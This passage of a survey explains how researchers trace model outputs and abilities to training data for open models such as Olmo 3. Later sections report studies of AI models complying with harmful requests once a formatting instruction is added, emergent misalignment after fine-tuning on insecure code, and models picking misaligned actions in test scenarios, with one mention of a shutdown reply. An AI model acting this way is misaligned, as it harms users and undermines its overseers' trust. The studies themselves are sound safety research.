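Short matches are weak evidence because people and models use the same common phrases. Barmina and colleagues searched training corpora for sentences that do not appear there in full. The longest match for each sentence still averaged 6.5 to 8 tokens, and the longest overall was 49. "I'm going on an adventure" is about as long as the average chance match.

In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking Olmo 3, a newer model, to write his conference biography. The model wrongly made him a co-founder of the company Cohere. OLMoTrace matched phrases such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", but none of the documents it highlighted had anything to do with him. The matches explained some of the wording but not the error, which a user would most want to trace.

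Long matches are more informative but much rarer. Barmina and colleagues built their own version of the tool, SimpleTrace, and used it on three models that had not gone through post-training, including Olmo 3 32B. When the prompt was an everyday sentence, fewer than 1% of the outputs contained a match of at least 50 tokens, so exact matching can only find fragments of most ordinary text. The share rose to between 9% and 14% when the prompt was the beginning of a training document. With no prompt, 41% of Olmo 3's outputs contained such a match, mostly coding exercises and other code.

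Some researchers use the lack of matches as evidence. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgements that OLMo 2 32B made in several languages. Little of the text matched the training data, and most matches were in the reasoning around a judgement rather than the judgement itself. This is good evidence that the model wasn't copying its judgements word for word, but it doesn't show where they came from, because a document can express the same view in different words.

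*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) shows that a model can reproduce a passage without having seen an exact copy. The researchers found 1,000 passages that a small OLMo 2 model could complete word for word, then trained another model on data with every exact copy removed. The second model could still complete a significant share of the passages. A likely reason is that the data still contained near-copies that differed by a few words, and an exact search would find only pieces of those.

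### Renamed variables in code

Programmers often copy code and change the names in it, and a model may do the same. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OLMoTrace could still find the source. The researchers cut fragments from a collection of 100,000 pieces of code. They gave each word that had more than three letters and appeared more than twice in a fragment a 20% chance of being replaced throughout it with a random string. They then measured how highly OLMoTrace ranked the original, using the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the original always comes first.

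They compared it with their own system, HybridSourceTracker. HybridSourceTracker first uses a neural network to pick the 100 pieces of code most similar to the fragment, then ranks them by how many short character sequences they share with the fragment.

| Length of fragment, in tokens | OLMoTrace | HybridSourceTracker |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.261 | 0.105 |
| 15 | 0.314 | 0.350 |
| 30 | 0.392 | 0.689 |
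| 60 | 0.443 | 0.896 |
| 120 | 0.534 | 0.954 |
| 240 | 0.591 | 0.982 |
| 480 | 0.673 | 0.993 |

OLMoTrace did better than HybridSourceTracker only on the shortest fragments, which rarely contain a renamed word. In longer fragments, every new name interrupts a match. The remaining matches are short pieces that many programs share, so the original often doesn't rank first. HybridSourceTracker doesn't need an unbroken match, so a few new names make little difference.

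The comparison seems slightly unfair to OLMoTrace, because only about half of HybridSourceTracker's fragments went through the renaming procedure. That can't explain gaps of 30 to 45 points, since HybridSourceTracker's average score fell by only about 3 points when the researchers raised the chance of replacement from 20% to 60%. Line breaks may also contribute to the gap, because OLMoTrace normally ends a span at each one. A 60-token fragment has six or seven lines on average, so even a perfect copy would break into several spans. Barmina and colleagues dropped this rule in SimpleTrace to avoid splitting code. Gurioli and colleagues report no OLMoTrace scores for unaltered code, which would have separated the effect of renaming from that of line breaks. They also took their fragments directly from the collection, so the test measures how well each system searches and doesn't show where a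 model's own code comes from.

### Newer models and looser searches

OLMoTrace originally covered three OLMo models. Ai2 extended it to Olmo 3 when it released that family in November 2025. In July 2026, Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* described the tool as linking the output of the institute's fully open Olmo models to matching text in their training data. It is unclear whether the tool covers Olmicro, a set of five small models that Ai2 announced in late November 2026 without mentioning OLMoTrace.

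Other groups can build their own versions of OLMoTrace for any model with public training data. Barmina and colleagues had to write SimpleTrace from the paper's description because Ai2 has released only part of the code. Indexing Olmo 3's pretraining data took 60,000 to 70,000 processor hours and 52 TB of storage. SimpleTrace found the same longest matches as their reconstruction of OLMoTrace and was about 19 times faster on copied text. Neither tool detects paraphrases.

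*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a paraphrase search. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar meanings. Given "olympics gold medal", it lists words close to "olympics" and drops those that don't occur in the corpus. It then extends each remaining word with words close to "gold", drops the combinations that don't occur, and does the same for "medal". Dropping combinations early keeps their number from growing too large. The system also allows for added or missing words. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of searches with queries of up to ten tokens took less than 0.28 seconds.

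Yoneda and colleagues used it to look for test questions that had leaked into training data. An exact search flagged 338 of 2,564 questions. The looser search flagged 36 more, and a manual check confirmed 29 of them. One asks for the larger of two numbers whose sum is 25 and whose difference is 11, and the corpus contains almost the same question with 139 and 19, followed by its solution. But the system compares single words, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States" or a sentence with a complete rewrite of it.

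*Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) compared a million outputs of OLMo 13B with post-training data. It found much more overlap by comparing the meaning of whole passages, represented as vectors, than by comparing strings of characters. However, post-training data makes up less than 0.04% of the tokens that OLMoTrace searches for the 32B model, and creating vectors for trillions of tokens would take far more computation. Similar meaning is also weaker evidence of copying than a long exact match.

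### Without the text there is nothing to index

OLMoTrace depends on the corpus more plainly than any gradient method, since those methods can at least compute the query's gradient without it. OLMoTrace searches a suffix array, which consists of positions in the training text, so the array cannot be built or searched without that text.

Releasing only part of the text is not enough either. If a developer released only "the cat sat" from the toy corpus, a search would find "the cat" but not "on the mat". An outsider couldn't tell whether the model had composed those words or copied them from the unreleased half. With the whole corpus, a failed search shows that the words do not occur there in that order. Neither Anthropic nor Cohere could draw that conclusion from its sample.

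When a model's training data is unknown, researchers can still search other collections for matching text. According to Ai2, Tuhin Chakrabarty's group at Stony Brook University looked for multi-word expressions that appear in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in infini-gram's web data. These expressions made up 41.6% of the text in bestselling self-published books with substantial AI-written passages, compared with 37.2% in bestsellers where a detector found no AI text. Chakrabarty calls such matches "circumstantial evidence" that supports a detector's verdict. They show that the expressions already existed, but not that any model trained on the books containing them.

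Gurioli and colleagues argue that developers should publish their training data or at least a searchable index of it. An index would let outsiders look up exact phrases without receiving the corpus, but they would have to trust that the developer had left nothing out of the index.

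## Mapping which parts of Olmo 3's corpus support which abilities

OLMoTrace needs little more than the text of Olmo 3's training data, but Ai2 released enough for gradient methods too. In its November 2025 announcement, *Olmo 3*, Ai2 promised the whole "model flow", meaning the data, code and checkpoints from every stage of training. The models have 7 billion or 32 billion parameters. A team led by Glenn Matlin at Georgia Tech used the smaller one to study whole abilities instead of single outputs. They asked which kinds of text support a model's reasoning about other people, and whether the same kinds support its reasoning about science.

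In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report that Olmo 3 draws on different parts of its corpus for a test of social reasoning than for three other tests. The study appeared at COLM 2026, a conference on language modelling, as *Capability Provenance in Language Models*. The difference in the scores is large, but one tiny category of text accounts for much of it. The follow-up experiments support the ranking of individual documents better than the mapping of abilities to parts of the corpus.

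### Open corpora in late 2026

A study like this needs a model whose training documents are public, and there are only a few large ones.

| Corpus | Contents | Models trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | About 6 trillion tokens, mostly web pages and PDFs | Olmo 3 |
| Common Pile | 8 TB of public-domain and openly licensed text | Comma |
| DCLM-Baseline | Filtered web pages | DCLM 7B |
| Marin's collection | 152 open datasets with 25.25 trillion tokens before cleaning | Marin |

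Dolma 3 repeats its better documents, so its 3.87 billion entries contain only 1.26 billion different documents. Ai2 also counts Apertus, from the Swiss AI initiative, among the fully open models.

Marin's collection is the largest of the four but the hardest to reconstruct. Held (2026) explains in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* that the project publishes its code and a list of sources but doesn't host the data. Anyone who wants the corpus has to download each dataset from its original publisher. This lets creators withdraw their work, but outsiders then can't rebuild the exact training corpus or compute gradients for the missing documents.

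### Sorting documents by topic and format

The researchers used WebOrganizer, a pair of classifiers that assign each web page one of 24 topics, such as Health, and one of 24 formats, such as Academic Writing, which makes 576 bins. They took up to 10,000 documents from each bin, or 5.68 million documents and about 10.5 billion tokens in total. They sampled the bins equally where possible because the largest has over 100,000 times as many documents as the smallest. Seventeen bins had fewer than 10,000 documents, and one had only 436.

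WebOrganizer's categories are designed for web pages, so the map leaves out the corpus's separate collections of code, mathematics, scientific papers and Wikipedia, which together make up about 13% of the documents. This matters most for the science benchmarks, since code and mathematics are plausible sources of the abilities they test.

The four benchmarks separate the subject of a question from the kind of ability it tests.

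| | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Social | SocialIQA: everyday social situations | MMLU Social Sciences: exam questions |
| STEM | ARC-Challenge: school science problems | MMLU STEM: exam questions |

The software used TrackStar, Google's compressed-gradient method, to score every sampled document against every benchmark. As in Cohere's study, the document gradients came from the base model and the query gradients from a fine-tuned version.

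The project took the equivalent of about 37,000 hours on an H200, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips. Computing the document gradients took 20,000 hours, classifying the corpus about 8,000, and the forgetting experiments 6,000. At the same rate, computing gradients for all 1.26 billion documents would take about 4.4 million hours.

### What averaging gains and what it hides

Matlin and colleagues consider the scores of single documents too noisy to interpret, so they average them. For a bin with D documents and a benchmark with Q questions,

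bin score = (1/D) Σⱼ (1/Q) Σ_q s(j, q),

where s(j, q) is the TrackStar score of document j for question q. Suppose that the true scores of two bins differ by 1, but each document's score has a random error of about 10. Comparing one document from each bin would reveal almost nothing. An average over 10,000 documents has an error of about 10/√10,000, or 0.1, so the difference becomes obvious.

Averaging works only if the errors are independent. If short question-and-answer pages scored too high because the benchmark also consists of short questions and answers, they would all share the same error, and averaging would not remove it.

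An average also doesn't show how influence varies within a bin. If 100 documents score 50 and the other 9,900 score 0, the average is 0.5, the same as if all 10,000 scored 0.5. The scores of helpful and harmful documents can also cancel out, making the bin look irrelevant.

The bin score measures a kind of text's influence per document, not its total contribution. The map gives every bin equal weight, although academic writing on science and technology supplies about 14% of the tokens in the classified part of the corpus and some bins supply almost none. When the researchers weighted the bins by tokens, the largest contributions to SocialIQA came from big technical and tutorial bins. The unweighted map is therefore a better guide to influence per document than to where the model learned most of its social reasoning.

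### One bin that stands out

To compare benchmarks, the researchers rescaled each one's 576 bin scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A bin at +2 is two standard deviations more helpful than the average bin. The correlation between two benchmarks shows whether the same bins score high for both. MMLU Social Sciences, ARC-Challenge and MMLU STEM correlate with one another at 0.76 to 0.86 (two figure captions in the June version give 0.53 as the lower end). SocialIQA correlates with them much less, at 0.06 to 0.22.

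The most extreme bin is the combination of Literature and Customer Support, which has the highest SocialIQA score of any bin and negative scores for the other three benchmarks. A negative score means that the gradients of the bin's documents tend to point away from the benchmark's. The last column of the table below is calculated from the published figures.

| Benchmark | Score of Literature × Customer Support | Correlation with SocialIQA | Correlation without this bin |
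|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | +16.00 | | |
| MMLU Social Sciences | −7.31 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| ARC-Challenge | −1.92 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| MMLU STEM | −5.75 | 0.09 | 0.35 |

Because the scores have a standard deviation of 1, their squares add up to 576. This bin alone contributes 16², or 256, which is 44% of all the variation in SocialIQA's profile. The correlation between two rescaled profiles is the average product of their scores, so the bin changes the correlation with MMLU Social Sciences by

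16.00 × (−7.31) / 576 ≈ −0.20.

Without the bin, SocialIQA is still the outlier, as Matlin and colleagues maintain, since correlations of about 0.36 are far below 0.76. But the published correlations make it look more isolated than it looks across the other 575 bins.

The bin is also tiny, with about 34,000 documents, and ranks 564th of 576 by number of tokens. Its pages average 245 words, and the paper describes them as book-club questions and answers, although WebOrganizer defines Customer Support as troubleshooting guides. The format classifier is about 92% accurate on average, so a bin this small could consist largely of misclassified pages. The bin's average score can't show whether the high score comes from many websites or from one site with a repeated template. HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the team's data page, now lists the scores of individual documents as public, so other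 researchers could check this.

### Is literature good for social reasoning?

The same problem affects averages over whole topics and formats. Customer Support is SocialIQA's highest-scoring format, at +1.07, but without the Literature bin its average would be +0.42, slightly below Documentation at +0.44. Literature is the topic that most favours SocialIQA over ARC-Challenge, with a gap of 0.91 that would shrink to 0.17 without its Customer Support pages.

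The paper's conclusion that social and scientific tests differ more in reasoning than in knowledge also depends on Literature. The researchers base it on the largest gap for any topic, which is 0.91 between the reasoning tests, for Literature, and 0.63 between the knowledge tests. Without Literature, the largest gap between the reasoning tests is 0.67, for Travel. The next-largest gaps are still wider for reasoning, so the conclusion may hold, but by a smaller margin.

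Half of the top 20 bins for SocialIQA contain conversation or personal writing, such as question-and-answer forums about social life. The other half contain formal text, including industrial documentation, which ranks second for SocialIQA and first for each of the other three benchmarks.

Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* suggests that conversational writing may contribute to reasoning in general, because it influenced both reasoning tests more than the knowledge tests. The evidence is thin. For SocialIQA, the book-club bin scored +17.6 on questions the model answered correctly and +4.5 on those it got wrong. For ARC-Challenge, which tests science questions, the scores were −0.8 and −6.8, so the bin was less harmful when the model was right, but still not helpful.

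The researchers also scored further tests of social, moral and linguistic ability. The book-club bin was positive for all six of the main tests, but the bins that helped most consistently across the wider set contained formal text, such as political and legal documentation. Several of these also helped with the STEM benchmarks. SocialIQA's profile may therefore reflect features of that particular test as well as social reasoning.

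### Making the model forget

Gradient scores can't establish that a model needs the documents they rank highly. To test this, Matlin and colleagues used machine unlearning, which trains a finished model to become worse at predicting chosen text. They trained a small set of added weights on the base model, using the gradient of the text to forget and the gradient of a broad sample of text to keep:

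g = g_keep / ‖g_keep‖ − g_forget / ‖g_forget‖.

Each update moves the weights in the direction opposite to g, which lowers the loss on the text to keep and raises it on the text to forget. Dividing each gradient by its length prevents either from dominating. Training normally stops when the model predicts the text to forget as badly as it predicted shuffled versions of that text before the updates began.

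For each of the 24 topics, one run made the model forget the 200 documents with the most influence on a benchmark, and another made it forget random documents from the same topic. With three random seeds, this gave 72 pairs of runs per benchmark. The table shows how many more percentage points of accuracy the model lost when it forgot the influential documents than the random ones.

| Benchmark | Median extra loss | 95% interval | Outcome |
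|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | +1.60 | +1.30 to +2.20 | Clear effect |
| MMLU STEM | +0.20 | −0.03 to +0.55 | Weak: significant in one of two tests |
| MMLU Social Sciences | +0.17 | −0.18 to +0.42 | Not significant |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 | Reversed: random documents did more damage |

The SocialIQA result is convincing as a comparison of documents, but it is weaker than its p-value of about 0.00001 suggests, because that test treats the three runs for each topic as independent evidence. A test on the topic averages gives a p-value of 0.022.

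According to the June version of the paper, the random sets were the same size as the influential sets, but HCAI-Lab says they had 1,000 documents. Larger random sets would not obviously favour the researchers' hypothesis, because forgetting more text should usually do more damage.

The reversal for ARC-Challenge is small because the forgetting hardly affected that test. Across 25 runs in a related experiment, accuracy fell by an average of 0.3 points, less than the variation between runs. The model did not measurably depend on the documents that TrackStar picked for ARC-Challenge.

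### What unlearning can and cannot prove

The comparison tests whether TrackStar can pick out important documents within a topic. It doesn't test whether the map identifies the right topics, because both runs in each pair use the same one. Ai2 describes the experiment as forgetting documents about literature, but the 1.60-point figure is a median over all 24 topics.

A separate set of runs, which made the model unlearn 2,000 documents from one topic at a time, comes closer to testing the map. Unlearning Education & Jobs documents lowered scores the most on average, and lowered SocialIQA by 2.7 points. Unlearning random documents from the whole corpus lowered SocialIQA about as much as unlearning documents from a typical topic, so most of the differences between topics are hard to distinguish from the side effects of unlearning.

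The researchers also did not test the book-club bin by itself, since they removed documents by topic and left individual bins to future work. In the 2,000-document runs, they excluded documents shorter than 512 tokens, which probably ruled out most of that bin's pages.

Attribution and unlearning can give different results about which topics matter. On ToMBench, a set of questions about what other people think and feel, making the model unlearn Social Life lowered accuracy on three social subtasks by 12 points on the main measure. Unlearning science and technology had almost no effect on a related measure. Yet TrackStar, the attribution method, ranked Social Life only in the middle, and across topics its scores had essentially no correlation with how much unlearning each topic hurt performance.

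The researchers also tested whether sorting documents by topic helps remove one ability while keeping the others. They measured selectivity as the damage to the intended benchmark divided by the average damage to the other three, then compared forgetting influential documents from one topic with forgetting influential documents from any topic. Using one topic made the damage 2.17 times as selective for SocialIQA and 1.45 times for MMLU STEM, but only 0.15 times for MMLU Social Sciences. The ratio for ARC-Challenge means little because the damage was so close to zero. These figures are for the best of three promising topics. When the researchers chose the topic by attribution scores alone, the ratio was 1.33 for SocialIQA and 0.25 for MMLU STEM.

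Like Google's tail-patch test, unlearning gives TrackStar a built-in advantage, because it moves the weights along the same gradients that TrackStar compares. Some extra damage is therefore expected, which makes the weak results on the other three benchmarks more worrying.

Even a large drop in accuracy would not prove that an ability came from the forgotten documents, because unlearning changes a finished model and can also affect how it handles other text. In their later proposal to use attribution when choosing pretraining data, Matlin and colleagues call unlearning an imperfect proxy because suppressed behaviour can return after training on unrelated facts and neighbouring knowledge can disappear. A small drop is ambiguous too, since the model may have learned the same thing from other documents.

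Training new models on different mixtures avoids these problems. Marin's developers did this when they chose their data. According to Held, they sorted the corpus into 200 buckets by topic and quality, trained more than 1,000 small models on different proportions of the buckets, and fitted a formula that predicts benchmark scores from those proportions. This directly measures the effect of changing the data, although the results may not carry over to larger models.

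### Does the map transfer to other corpora?

The June version of the study covers only Olmo 3 and leaves other corpora as an open question. In late July, the project page for *Capability Provenance in Language Models* listed runs on Comma and DCLM 7B as in progress. By late August, HCAI-Lab said the forgetting test had been repeated "end-to-end" on both models, with results in Appendices L and M. Appendix L of the June version contains the computing costs, so the researchers had evidently revised the paper by then.

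HCAI-Lab lists evaluation files for both models but doesn't give the outcome for either. It is therefore still unclear whether the map transfers.

The map may well differ between corpora, because the same bin label can cover different text. In Dolma 3, the Literature × Customer Support bin contains book-club discussions. In the Common Pile, which is limited to public-domain and openly licensed text, that bin could contain quite different pages, or hardly any. A developer therefore could not assume from Olmo 3's map that adding text with this label would improve another model's social reasoning.

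However, a map made mostly of noise would also change from one model to the next. Comma and DCLM 7B differ from Olmo 3 in their training as well as their data, so comparing the three can't show which difference matters. A better check would be to map two models trained on the same corpus. If their maps were similar to each other but not to those of models trained on other corpora, the data would be the likely cause.

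## Tracing unwanted behaviour to documents, tokens and concepts

The Olmo 3 map averages influence over whole regions of a corpus, so a developer can't use it to decide what to delete when a model misbehaves. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, reduced toxic language much more by scoring individual tokens than by scoring whole documents. Removing the worst-scoring documents and training again had little effect.

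### Deleting the highest-scoring documents

The researchers trained Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, on one billion tokens of web text. Their queries were prompts and continuations from RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark for toxic output, limited to continuations that an automatic classifier judged toxic. They averaged the gradients of these continuations and used EK-FAC to score every training document against the average. Then they deleted the highest-scoring documents and trained a new model from scratch.

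Deleting the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half reduced it by 33%, but the new model was worse at language. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by 21%, and its accuracy at guessing the last word of a story passage fell by 13%.

A simpler filter, which used the classifier to flag training documents and replaced them with clean text, did better. It reduced toxicity by 39% to 46%, depending on the measure, without raising perplexity. The comparison favours this filter because the same classifier also graded the models' outputs. Even so, influence functions did poorly for a method that has the advantage of using the model.

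Coalson and colleagues give two reasons. First, toxic text also contains full stops and words such as "the", so part of the query gradient has nothing to do with toxicity. Second, as with TrackStar, many weak scores in a long document can add up to more than the high scores from a short abusive passage. Suppose a forum thread has three abusive words that score 5 each and 1,997 other tokens that score 0, while a news report has 2,000 tokens that score 0.01 each. The thread totals 15 and the report 20, so the report ranks above the thread.

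### Penalizing tokens instead

To remove what toxic and ordinary text have in common, the researchers also averaged the gradients of non-toxic continuations and subtracted them. Write ḡ_toxic and ḡ_safe for the two average loss gradients. The score of token j in document i is

s(i, j) = (ḡ_toxic − ḡ_safe)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(token j of document i).

High scores on isolated tokens are often spurious, so the researchers looked for documents where high scores cluster. They counted the tokens in each document that scored in the top 1% of the corpus, added up those tokens' scores, and ranked documents by a combination of the two numbers. They then worked down this list, selecting the high-scoring tokens and one neighbour on each side, until they had 2% of the corpus.

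Then they trained new models with a different loss:

−Σ log p(ordinary tokens) + λ Σ log p(selected tokens).

The first sum is the usual loss. The second penalizes the model for giving a selected token a high probability, and λ controls the strength of the penalty. They set λ to 1. With larger values, training broke down and the models repeated tokens endlessly.

The researchers generated 25 continuations for each test prompt. The table shows the highest toxicity score among the 25, averaged over prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

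| Model | Highest toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.557 → 0.101 | 56.0% → 5.4% | 25.8 → 26.8 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.571 → 0.135 | 57.5% → 8.5% | 20.8 → 21.9 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.585 → 0.118 | 59.1% → 6.5% | 18.7 → 22.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.584 → 0.127 | 59.3% → 8.5% | 17.8 → 23.0 |

The first measure fell 4.2- to 5.5-fold and the second 6.8- to 10.4-fold. Others cite these results together as a "4 to 10-fold" reduction. Matlin and colleagues also apply that range to implicit toxicity, such as politely expressed stereotypes, but on this benchmark implicit toxicity fell only 2.1- to 2.8-fold. Fluency declined slightly for the smallest model and considerably for Llama-3.2-1B, whose perplexity rose by 29%. Coalson and colleagues think the larger models lost more fluency because they had so little training data.

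Much of the reduction came from the penalty rather than from better attribution. For Pythia-410M, the classifier filter lowered the first measure from 0.57 to 0.36. Skipping the selected tokens during training, without penalizing them, lowered it to 0.30, and penalizing them lowered it to 0.14. So the token scores identified somewhat better targets than the classifier. Matlin and colleagues note that the study leaves open whether a token classifier that takes little compute would do as well.

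The penalty also works on models that became toxic from other training data. The researchers applied it while fine-tuning already pretrained models, and saw the largest improvement in Pythia-2.8B, which its developers had pretrained on the Pile. The researchers had searched for toxic tokens only in their own sample of web text, so they never scored most of the text that made this model toxic. A large drop in toxicity is therefore not evidence that the selected tokens originally caused the model's toxicity.

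A test on the model's activations supports this reading. The difference between a model's average activations on toxic and non-toxic prompts defines a toxicity direction. When the researchers pushed the activations of the penalized Pythia-1B backwards along its own toxicity direction, it produced toxic text for every prompt. The model seems to have learned how to produce toxic text and also to suppress it.

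Computing time may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Scoring a billion tokens with Llama-3.2-1B takes 145 hours on one H100 chip, but using Pythia-160M as a proxy model, along with some other optimizations, cuts this to 7.5 hours with similar results. At that rate, the 6 trillion tokens of Dolma 3 would take about 45,000 hours, not much more than the whole Olmo 3 mapping project. But nobody has shown that such a small proxy would find the right tokens for a model hundreds of times its size.

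### Using a trait as the query

A direction in the model's activations can also replace a specific answer as the query. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) does this because ordinary influence functions explain the probability of one particular answer, including its incidental wording. In one example from the paper, a model recommends violent revenge and also mentions identity checks and free-speech law. The ordinary method returned training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, while the paper's method returned examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

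Let a(x) be the activations at one layer when the model reads text x, and let v be a direction that represents a trait such as "evil". The strength of the trait is the dot product f(x) = vᵀa(x). Concept Influence replaces the gradient of the query's loss with the gradient of f:

influence of z = −∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The minus sign, which Kowal and colleagues leave out, makes a positive score mean that training on z strengthens the trait. The formula still needs a test prompt x and the text of every candidate z. But the investigator now chooses v in advance, so the result depends on how well v captures the trait.

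They also derive faster versions by dropping parts of the formula. The fastest, the vector filter, is vᵀa(z), which measures how strongly the training example itself expresses the trait. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds. Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, excluding the time needed to estimate the Hessian.

All of the experiments concern fine-tuning, not pretraining. Most involve emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. Depending on the dataset, the bad half contained offensive opinions, insecure code, wrong medical advice or faulty mathematics. They scored the examples, removed either the highest- or the lowest-scoring ones, and fine-tuned again.

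Concept Influence separated good and bad examples better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. A small part of the data could cause most of the unwanted behaviour. Fine-tuning on the full insecure-code mixture gave an "evil" score of about 1 out of 100, but fine-tuning on only the most influential examples gave a score about ten times as high. The vector filter did well when the bad data resembled the test questions, as with medical advice, but sometimes failed completely on the faulty mathematics.

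On a real dataset of conversations with an assistant, the methods ranked differently. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the full dataset raised its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3 and a measure of instruction-following from 38 to 67. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest gave an evil score of 0.8 and the same instruction-following score of 67. No other method, including Concept Influence, did better. The differences in the evil score are tiny on a scale of 100, so this is better evidence that most of the data was unnecessary than that one attribution method is superior.

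### The preference data behind OLMo

Preference training comes later still. Each example is a prompt with two answers, one marked as accepted and one as rejected, and training makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the other. The data is a few hundred thousand such pairs instead of billions of documents, so it is practical for researchers to edit it and retrain.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, begins with a fault in OLMo 2 7B. Before preference training, the model refused certain harmful requests. Afterwards, it often complied if the request came with a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

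For 150 such prompts, the researchers took the answers from before and after preference training, ran both through the earlier checkpoint, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The average difference is a vector that represents the fault. They computed the same kind of difference for the accepted and rejected answers in each of the 378,000 training pairs, then ranked the pairs by how closely their vectors matched the direction of the fault vector. In the top five pairs, the accepted answer complied with an explicit or demeaning request and the rejected answer refused.

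Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs reduced harmful answers by 78%, but made the model slightly worse at mathematics. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, and leaving out the answers from the four worst models reduced harmful answers by 84%. The ranking cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language model that read every pair. Both alternatives did better than the ranking when the researchers removed only a few pairs, but worse when they removed 30,000.

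In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, also at Goodfire, tried to predict such faults before training. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, to find features more common in accepted answers than in rejected ones. They tested the predictions on Llama-3.1-8B, trained with Dolci, the data Ai2 made for Olmo 3. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed across the whole dataset, and 58% for particular kinds of prompt.

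Dolci contains preference pairs that reward compliance with harmful requests, often requests framed as fiction. Preference training weakened safeguards in models of 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, including two versions of Olmo. *Where do LLM values come from* reports the same pattern in Olmo 3 7B, which became safer during fine-tuning and less safe during preference training. Ai2 points out that this work needed the individual pairs, the intermediate checkpoints, the training recipes and the evaluations.

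Some faults were harder to fix. One cluster of pairs rewarded fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Ai2 describes this as a change in Olmo, but the reported tests used Llama-3.1-8B trained on Olmo's data. Bhalla and colleagues filtered out the matching pairs, but preference training still increased such stories. They then found a much larger cluster of similar examples in the data for the previous training stage. They tried to fix four faults of this specific kind, and only one, invented web links, improved by a statistically significant amount.

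### When removing the right examples changes nothing

Rosser and Lee had the same problem with Olmo 3 7B in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned the model on a 1% sample of Ai2's data, about 25,000 examples. They then used EK-FAC, activation methods and a language model as judge to look for the examples that caused seven behaviours, such as using bold type or telling people that their feelings are valid. For most behaviours, removing the 10% of examples ranked highest had no more effect than removing 10% at random.

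The methods did have some use. To check this, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, used each method to choose half of the mixture to remove, and measured how often the model gave misaligned answers.

| How they chose the 6,000 examples to remove | Share that were financial advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | | 18.7% |
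| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe (a classifier of activations) | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97% | 0.0% |

So the methods could find a planted cause, although EK-FAC did only slightly better than chance. With the real data, there may have been no separate cause to find. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feeling", yet removing 10% of the data didn't stop the model from using that combination. Deleting every bold marker from the examples didn't reduce the model's use of bold, and the habits appeared even when the researchers fine-tuned only on coding problems.

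Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of these habits as part of an assistant persona during mid-training, and that any fine-tuning on conversations brings the persona out. Refusal was the exception, since removing the right examples reduced it and adding them back restored it. This fits Goodfire's success with a fault that also involved refusal. For other behaviours, the source may not be in the fine-tuning data.

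### Changing what the corpus says about AI

The most direct evidence about pretraining comes from training models on different corpora, without attribution scores. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. One model had the ordinary corpus. For another, they used a blocklist to replace documents about AI, about 9% of the total. Two more had the ordinary corpus plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

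They tested the models on 4,174 questions that put an AI assistant in a difficult situation and offer one aligned and one misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of these questions. The other 1,503 had no matching documents.

| Pretraining text about AI | Misaligned choices, covered situations | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
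| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The aligned documents had a large effect, which carried over to situations they didn't cover and persisted through further training. After identical fine-tuning and preference training, and when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained with the aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit.

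The evidence that text about misaligned AI does harm is weaker. Adding more of it made no difference in situations the extra text didn't cover, and after the later training stages the model trained on it was less misaligned than the ordinary one. Removing text about AI helped, but the blocklist removed neutral discussion as well as alarming stories, so their effects can't be separated. Because the list included fictional machines such as HAL 9000, this experiment is the closest thing to a retraining test of the idea that stories shaped the shutdown reply in Anthropic's 2023 study.

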